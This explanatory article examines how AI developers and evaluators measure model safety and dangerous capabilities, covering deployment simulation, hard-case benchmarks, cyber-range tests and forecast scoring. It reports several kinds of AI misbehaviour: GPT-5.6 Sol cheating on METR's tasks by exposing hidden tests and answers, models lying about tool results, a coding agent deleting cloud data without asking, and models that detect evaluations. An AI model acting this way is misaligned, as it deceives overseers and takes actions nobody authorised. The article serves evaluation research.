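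The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so "ordinary use" here means ordinary chat. It tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of forbidden content and nine kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

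For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### What GPT-5.4 did after release

The next table compares the real violation rates with three forecasts, all per 100,000 replies. The March forecast restates the ordinary-use figures from the system card, and the April forecast comes from the improved simulation. Williams and colleagues based the forecast in the last column on hard-case scores. In each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) relating the hard-case failure rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to those models' real violation rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate from its hard-case failure rate.

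| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, real | March forecast | April forecast | Forecast from hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Sexual | 88.7 | 110.2 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Sexual/minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
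| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The real violation rate rose in all four categories where the March tests had disagreed, as the hard cases had predicted and the ordinary-use sample had not. The rate for hate more than doubled. The rise in harassment is only a little over one standard error, so it could be chance. Across all nine categories, GPT-5.4's hard-case scores in March correctly predicted the direction of change in seven, and the ordinary-use figures in only four.

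A flaw in OpenAI's comparison is probably part of the reason. The column labels in the March card suggest that it compared GPT-5.2's real replies with GPT-5.4's simulated ones. The simulation tends to understate some kinds of violation whichever model it runs. Even the improved simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, a third below the real rate of 56.0. An error that large would make almost any new model look like an improvement.

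Comparing simulated replies with other simulated replies removes most of the problem. The apparent fall in harassment shrinks from 17% to 3%, and the estimates for hate and sexual/minors change from a fall to a rise, which matches what happened in reality. The April simulation gets the direction of change right in seven of the nine categories, as do the hard cases, though the seven categories are not the same.

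Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, violation rates in real use varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) while a model was in use.

### Direction of change over three launches

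Across the three launches, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the hard cases did. Williams and colleagues count 13 changes in which a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, among the nine categories that both methods cover. The simulation predicted the direction of 12, and the hard cases predicted 7. A forum post with the same title as their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, credits these results to the GPT-5.4 study, but they pool all three launches.

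| New model | Large changes | Simulation right | Hard cases right | Simulation right, all nine categories | Hard cases right, all nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Counting small changes as well as large ones narrows the lead to 20 against 16. There is a case for dropping the small ones, since nobody needs to predict that self-harm violations will go from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000. But the researchers could only tell which changes were large by looking at the outcomes, which a developer deciding whether to release a model can't do.

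Three of the hard cases' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score and Williams and colleagues counted the ties as wrong predictions. Without the ties, the hard cases got 7 of 10 predictions right and the simulation got 9 of 10. That gap is much smaller, but a test that can't detect any change in extremism still has a real weakness.

The hard-case scores also moved together between releases, while the real violation rates did not. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, every hard-case score that changed got worse, while real violations rose in five categories and fell in four. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, every hard-case score that changed got better, while real violations fell in six categories and rose in three. The hard-case set may mostly measure something general, such as how strictly a model applies the policy to borderline requests.

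### How close the predicted rates were

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, gives the simulation's median error over all three launches as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors are roughly ten times worse.

As a baseline, Williams and colleagues predicted that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Based on the rates they give for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the April simulation and this baseline both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The simulation's forecast was too low for eight of the eleven kinds of forbidden content.

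The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline. They graded both with the logarithmic score, averaged over every sampled reply, including harmless ones, so the comparison avoids selection on outcomes. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed.

Two categories had most of the influence on that result. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools 206.8 times per 100,000 replies, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation had predicted 198.2. But the simulation predicted 127.2 cases of fabricated facts when the real figure was 322.3, and GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 would have been a much closer forecast. The gain in the first category and the loss in the second almost exactly cancel. Rare categories such as extremism barely affect the average, because the logarithmic score of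 a low forecast depends mostly on how many failures occur.

The largest miss was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that only the environment differed, the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error from using an older model's conversations would have been about 2.5.

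The simulation beat the forecasts from hard cases, but by less than the team's blind analysis in April suggested. In that analysis, the simulation had the better logarithmic score in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had weakened the hard-case forecasts, and after they corrected it, the simulation was ahead in six of nine (p = 0.047). Because they corrected the error after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmed.

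Forecasts from hard cases were worst when a model had a perfect score. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, while GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7% of them. From this, the fitted line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4. For extremism, the line predicted 0.1, and the real rate was 4.6. OpenAI's models had stopped failing the old hard prompts but still failed new ones at a low rate in ordinary conversations.

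### Later forecasts

OpenAI still uses the simulation alongside the hard cases, and the two still give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, up 40% from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. The hard-case score for the same category barely changed, from 0.944 to 0.948. The hard-case score for gore fell from 0.800 to 0.708, but the simulation showed no significant change there. OpenAI tested each category at a loose significance threshold and didn't correct for testing many at once, so one or two false alarms would not be surprising.

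The company also reported that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Without that check, the forecasts don't test the method.

One check on the newer system succeeded. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol working as a coding agent for its own employees and predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than from GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, monitoring found an increase of about the size predicted. Coding agents are hard to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, so another model has to make up the tools' responses. In September, OpenAI used more than 54,000 pieces of internal Codex work to simulate GPT-6 Astra.

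### Sets built from past failures

Some hard-case sets consist of conversations in which an earlier model made mistakes. OpenAI's factuality tests include ChatGPT conversations that users of its previous models flagged as containing errors. On this set, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but only 3% fewer of its replies contained an error, because it made more claims per reply. In *GPT 5.5*, his commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether these results showed a general improvement.

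A test set built from one model's failures is biased against that model, so flagged conversations should favour its successor. Suppose an old model and a new one each make a factual error in 10% of all conversations, but not always in the same ones. Users flag a thousand conversations in which the old model was wrong, and both models answer them again. The old model errs in 700, because many of its errors come from lasting gaps in its knowledge. The new model has different gaps and errs in 250. The new model's error rate appears 64% lower, although both models err equally often in ordinary use.

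The developer may also have trained the new model to fix errors that users flagged. The improvement on those errors is real, but it is weak evidence about errors that users did not flag.

OpenAI's July results fit this argument. For the flagged conversations, the GPT-5.6 card reports how often replies contain any factual error and how often they repeat the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. A model with different weaknesses would show this pattern even if it were no more accurate in general, and so would a model whose developer had corrected the flagged errors one by one.

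A better test is to compare the improvement on flagged conversations with the improvement on conversations that nobody selected for failure. OpenAI has published figures for this comparison. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: the flagged conversations; difficult medical, legal and financial questions; and a representative set of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. If the flagged set favoured successors, the improvement should be largest there.

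| New model | Fewer errors, fact-heavy sample | Fewer errors, flagged conversations | Fewer errors, high-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | about 60% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 30% | about 30% | over 60% |

Neither model gained more on the flagged set than on the fact-heavy sample. This counts against a large successor advantage in these results, but it doesn't settle the general question. OpenAI had described the flagged set by the day it released GPT-5.5 Instant, so the conversations in it must then have come from older models. If OpenAI hasn't refreshed the set since, GPT-5.5 Instant was itself a successor, and the August comparison includes no model whose conversations users flagged.

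The fairness test has the same limitation, because OpenAI picked its prompts using the replies of GPT-4o-mini, which isn't in the published comparison. In each conversation, a user mentions a name more common among men or women and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies to the two kinds of name differ in harmful, stereotyped ways. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.00997 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.0088, where lower is better.

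Among these newer models, the prompts penalise whichever one has kept the most of GPT-4o-mini's habits. A model that has developed a new kind of bias could still score well. To find out whether the steady improvement is real, OpenAI would have to run the same test on randomly chosen prompts, and the cards don't include those results.

The Production Benchmarks offer a rougher test, since OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. In the three launches that Williams and colleagues studied, the new model had a worse hard-case score than its predecessor in 14 of the 24 comparisons that were not ties. But the older model in each pair may not be one whose failures went into the set, so these results show only that any advantage for the newer models wasn't large enough to hide real deterioration.

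### Comparisons between companies

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for OpenAI's models had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 in the main study, which used recent private data. The forecasts were still right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, averaged over the categories. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour that mostly arises when a model uses tools, because WildChat contains few conversations with tool use.

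Sheahan and Carroll then ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke deception, help with misuse and other serious failures. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

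This is the best evidence that targeted tests can rank models much as ordinary conversations do, and it came from two very different sets of prompts. But Petri's scenarios don't come from one model's recorded failures, so they avoid the selection that produces the sharpest reversals. The models also span several generations, which makes the order easier to preserve. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts. In that case it would agree with WildChat but be a poor measure of the serious failures Petri targets. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the models' names from release dates.

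Models can also often tell that invented tests are tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but 98.9% to 100% of items in conventional tests. Its written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of one set of scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score on an invented hard-case set will be too good. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks should suffer less from this because they use real conversations.

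### Failures too rare for an ordinary-use sample

OpenAI says that adversarial tests and *red-teaming*, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail, are still needed alongside the simulation for rare or severe risks. It does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

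Rarer failures are hard to catch even with a much larger sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Even if the sample did include one, a single case would be very weak evidence about whether the new model fails more often than the old one.

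Deliberate misuse is different because attackers don't pick requests at random. A weakness that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion conversations can be easy for an attacker to find, and the attacker can then use it repeatedly. Hard cases and red-teaming are direct ways to look for such weaknesses. How often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters more for hateful text, because much of its harm depends on how often it reaches people. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz writes that he cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements so long as such statements are rare in practice.

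Williams and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. An evaluator could oversample conversations in which failures are likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This would make moderately rare failures measurable without a huge sample. It would not help when a new model has abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked, because the old conversations may contain nothing that could trigger the new failures.

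## When is it right to score only the hardest dangerous-capability tasks?

A *dangerous-capability test* gives a model a harmful task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and records whether it succeeds, so a pass is the worrying result. It measures what the model can do when somebody wants it to cause harm, not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Evaluators use these tests to find out whether a model can do the dangerous thing at all and which of several models is most capable. The hardest tasks are the right evidence of whether a model can do it at all, but there are often too few of them to rank models.

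### What a single success shows

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it has access to the network.

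The seven unfinished runs don't weaken that conclusion, and a high score on easier exercises would not strengthen it. Averaging in the easier exercises would only make the result depend on how many of them AISI happened to include. Choosing the task for its difficulty also does no harm here. Even if AISI had picked The Last Ones because every earlier model had failed it, a completed attack would still show that the model can carry it out.

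A success does have to be genuine, so leaked answers and grading mistakes don't count. It may also need to be repeatable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as unlocked only if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs, to exclude lucky successes. This rule can understate the danger. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would meet it only about 8% of the time, yet an attacker who could make 50 runs would almost certainly succeed at least once.

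Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. In the April tests, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

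A success also shows only what the model can do under the test conditions. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### Which tasks separate two models

Ranking models requires tasks on which their results differ. Suppose model A has twice model B's odds of passing each task. The table shows the gap between their pass rates on tasks of different difficulty, and roughly how many runs of each model an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

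| B's pass rate | A's pass rate | Gap | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 points | 1,200 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 280 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 130 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 490 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 points | 2,400 |

A is better by the same factor in every row, but the evaluator needs nine times as many runs to detect the difference on a task that B passes 2% of the time as on one that B passes half the time. When both models nearly always fail, or nearly always pass, their results can't differ much. In item response models, which testing specialists developed for exams, how much a task reveals about ability is measured by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of passing. This is largest at 50% and half as large at about 15% and 85%.

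*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether this principle could make it cheaper to rank agents. An agent here is a model plus its *scaffold*, the software that manages its tools, memory and retries. The paper used published results from eight benchmarks, mostly of coding, web browsing and other computer work. The largest, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had 101 agents that each attempted 89 tasks five times. The others had 13 to 38 agents, and most recorded only one run per task.

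His rule keeps only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. To test it, he held out some of the agents, chose tasks using the results of the rest, and checked whether those tasks ranked the agents in the same order as the full benchmark. This avoids the circularity of scoring a model on tasks chosen using its own failures. He repeated the test in several ways, such as holding out every agent with a particular scaffold or predicting each agent from those submitted earlier. He then compared the rule with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks.

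| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of 30–70% | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Even spread of difficulty | 0.875 |
| Added one at a time to best predict full scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The 30–70% rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks where it worked. It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of the 65 tasks fell in the range. SciCode lowers most of the averages in the table. Without it, the average rises to 0.94 for the rule and 0.88 for random selection, so the rule has a modest advantage. But a single random subset can do much worse than average. The worst draw on one web-browsing benchmark had a correlation of 0.54.

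The easiest tasks did nearly as well as the middle ones largely because these benchmarks are hard. On four of the eight, the easiest tasks were almost the same ones the 30–70% rule selected. On the programming benchmark USACO, where only 14% overlapped, the easiest tasks did clearly worse (0.861 against 0.938).

The hardest tasks ranked agents badly because most agents failed them all. They were even worse at predicting an agent's full score, and guessing the average score for every agent was more accurate. Ndzomga concludes that leaving out the hardest tasks matters more than exactly which other tasks are chosen.

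That conclusion has two limits. His standard of correctness is the full benchmark, which includes the selected tasks, so some agreement is built in. The correlation also weights all agents equally, and the two best agents are only one of the 5,050 pairs among Terminal-Bench's 101 agents. The best agent may solve a task 60% of the time and the second-best 30%, even if only 5% of all agents solve it.

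This explains an apparent conflict with *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which argues that the useful part of a benchmark increasingly lies in its hardest items. In the paper's theoretical model, an item separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. It stops separating them when they all pass or all fail it, and it loses value if they have seen it in training. A task that the leading models pass about half the time will usually be among the hardest for weaker models. To rank the leading models, an evaluator should therefore choose tasks using pass rates for models of similar strength, not for every model ever tested.

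AISI's shorter hacking exercises show why difficulty ratings soon go out of date. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports results on the six exercises that take human experts more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text it could process. These are the longest tasks in the set, but they can no longer show which of the two models is better.

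### Six completed attacks against three

The Last Ones is harder, and both models sometimes fail it, so it could in principle distinguish them. In the May results, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to establish a twofold lead.

Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, shows why. If the two models are equally good, the nine successes are equally likely to have fallen on any nine of the 20 runs. Mythos Preview gets six or more of them in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible arrangements, or 18.5%. GPT-5.5 is just as likely to get six or more, so equally good models would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time ($p \approx 0.37$).

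GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would have needed 9 completions to reach the usual 5% threshold; 8 would give a $p$ of about 0.07. If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, AISI would need between forty and fifty runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because each run can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The earlier Mythos checkpoint also completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, so these results don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better.

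More runs would settle which model is better at this particular attack, but not which is better at hacking in general, because The Last Ones is one network. Mythos Preview does lead on other tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% intervals, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap. Epoch AI says that many of the benchmarks used in early comparisons were close to saturated, which hid the gap until harder ones came out. Some people had also compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that performed very similarly.

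Epoch AI also found that no other model had finished Cooling Tower, which the newer Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 runs. Adding those runs makes the totals 9 of 20 against 3 of 20 and lowers $p$ to about 0.08. The result is still inconclusive, but the second hard task strengthened the evidence more than the first task alone would suggest.

None of this affects a decision about whether these models can carry out such an attack. GPT-5.5 completed it three times, so both models can.

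### When the model cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that exploited the test environment to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

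METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR (2026) said in its June post on the evaluation that it considered none of these a robust measurement. How cheating is counted also affects Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

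Discarding the disputed runs is selection on outcomes, because what happened during a run decides whether it counts. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times and gets stuck six times, and in five of those six it then cheats. Its honest success rate is 40%. Discarding the five runs with cheating raises the rate to 80%, or four out of five, because the model was failing in every run that was discarded.

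Now suppose that a different model would solve the same task honestly 80% of the time, but it cheats in a random half of its runs without trying to solve the task first. Ten runs might again produce four honest successes, one honest failure and five cases of cheating. For this model, discarding the cheating runs gives the true rate of 80%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. The two models have identical records, so the evaluator can't tell from the totals which treatment is correct. The evaluator can conclude only that the model could have solved the task honestly in between 40% and 90% of the runs, provided all the cheating was caught.

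Rerunning a task until the model produces an honest run creates the same bias as discarding the runs in which it cheated, because both methods keep only the honest runs. It is better to fix the bugs and run the whole task again. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might also help.

For Sol, discarding runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks determine a long time horizon, so the estimate had to rely on a curve extended from shorter tasks. This is a large part of why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

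Smaller choices can also change models' scores by different amounts. In January, METR (2026) reported that new tasks and testing software had raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, but lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as its tasks became too easy.

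### What a capability threshold needs

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will treat a model as more dangerous, usually by adding safeguards. Whether a model has reached it depends on the best performance a competent user could get from the model, not on its average over a convenient set of tasks. *Elicitation*, the work of drawing out that performance, includes writing good prompts, providing suitable tools, and allowing enough attempts and computing power.

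McFadyen and colleagues tested how much scores change when the limit on tokens per run is raised well above what evaluators typically use. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 points. On two software benchmarks whose limits were already generous, the gains were about one point or less. All ten models they tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

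Newer models generally did better with large allowances, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. A low limit can therefore understate the newest models' abilities most and make the gap between them and older models look too small. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of allowances, to indicate what both poorly resourced and well-funded attackers could do. They used one simple scaffold throughout, so they describe their results as a lower bound.

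A token limit can be useful for ranking models even when it is bad for judging whether they have crossed a capability threshold. AISI caps its shorter hacking exercises at 2.5 million tokens per run, because without the cap the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. AISI accepts that the cap understates what the models can do in order to get results it can compare over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, where it wants to see how far an attack can get.

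Choosing how many attempts to allow involves a similar trade-off. In the results that Epoch AI collected, AISI reports average success on single attempts, while OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass OpenAI's test 81% of the time, which is useful to know if an attacker can keep trying. But models with chances of 30% and 60% would both pass more than 99% of the time, so the test would barely distinguish them.

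If two models are both above the threshold for safeguards, or both below it, ranking them doesn't help decide whether each one needs those safeguards, however far apart they are. A developer would be wrong to treat a model as safe because a rival scored higher, or as dangerous merely because it came first.

Comparing a model with existing ones can still help when direct measurement fails. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, although it trusted none of its three time-horizon estimates for the model. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. This reasoning works only if the existing models are below the threshold and the other scores don't have the same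 cheating problem. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

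## Why does scoring risk forecasts only after failures reward alarmists?

A dangerous-capability test can ignore unsuccessful attempts because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a risk forecast has to be judged on uneventful cases as well as failures. Someone who puts the chance of a failure at 5% expects about 19 uneventful cases for every failure, so most of the evidence about her forecast comes from the uneventful ones.

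Suppose a model fails in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones. A careful forecaster gives every conversation a 5% chance of failure. An alarmist says every conversation will fail. Their average Brier scores depend on which conversations the evaluator counts.

| Conversations scored | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
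| The 50 failures | 0.9025 | 0 |

An alarmist who always forecasts failure with certainty gets a perfect score when only failures are scored. He would get the same score on any model, without knowing anything about it.

Lerch and colleagues call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and an honest forecaster will look foolish. Seismologists, for example, have a reason to warn of disaster after every tremor if they can be prosecuted for missing one. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

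Jacob Bernoulli argued in 1713 that even the most foolish prediction might win praise when a rare event happens to occur. Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang's 2010 study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The forecasters who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Denrell and Fang argued that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgment.

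### How outcome weights change the best forecast

Scoring only the failures is the extreme case of a more common practice, which is to count failures more heavily than other outcomes. Say the evaluator multiplies the penalty by $w_1$ when a failure happens and by $w_0$ when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability of failure is $p$ and reports $r$ then has an expected Brier penalty of

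$$w_1\,p\,(1-r)^2 + w_0\,(1-p)\,r^2.$$

Raising $r$ slightly reduces the first term and increases the second. The two effects balance when $w_1\,p\,(1-r) = w_0\,(1-p)\,r$, so the report with the lowest expected penalty is

$$r^* = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}.$$

If the weights are equal, $r^* = p$, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. If failures count ten times as much and $p$ is 0.05, the best report is $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95)$, or about 0.34. The best report multiplies the forecaster's odds of failure by $w_1/w_0$, so here odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19.

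| Forecaster's belief | Best report, failures weighted 10 to 1 | Best report, 100 to 1 | Best report, only failures scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. For any rule $S$, the expected weighted penalty is $w_1\,p\,S(r,1) + w_0\,(1-p)\,S(r,0)$. Dividing this by $w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)$, which the forecaster can't affect, gives $r^*\,S(r,1) + (1-r^*)\,S(r,0)$. This is the unweighted expected penalty for someone who believes the probability of failure is $r^*$, and under a proper rule that person minimizes it by reporting $r^*$.

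A reader who knows the weights, and is sure that the forecaster reported whatever would get the best expected score under them, can work backwards from a reported 34% to a belief of 5%. If the evaluator scores only failures, the reader can't recover the belief, because every forecaster's best report is 100%, whatever they believe.

By the same arithmetic, a forecasting model trained to minimise an outcome-weighted penalty will learn to output something near $r^*$. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) makes this objection to outcome-weighted scores and trains its models with weighted scores that remain proper.

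Many outcomes are quantities, such as millimetres of rain or money lost, so a forecast is a whole probability distribution. Lerch and colleagues credit the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan. If the true density of the outcome is $g(y)$ and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

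The forecaster's best forecast is the density she believes in, multiplied at each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescaled to add up to 1. If the weight is 1 above some flood level and 0 below it, her best forecast puts no probability below that level. Even if she thinks a flood has a 5% chance, she scores best by reporting that it is certain. The pass-fail formula is the special case with only two outcomes.

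Economists had found this problem in real tests. *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011) pointed out that existing tests based on weighted likelihoods favoured whichever forecast put more probability in the region of interest. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) criticised a recent test of this kind because forecasters could improve their expected scores by reporting forecasts they didn't believe.

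### A forecaster who always adds 2.5

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with a simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3. Someone who knows $\mu$ can therefore predict a third of the variance in outcomes, and the rest is random.

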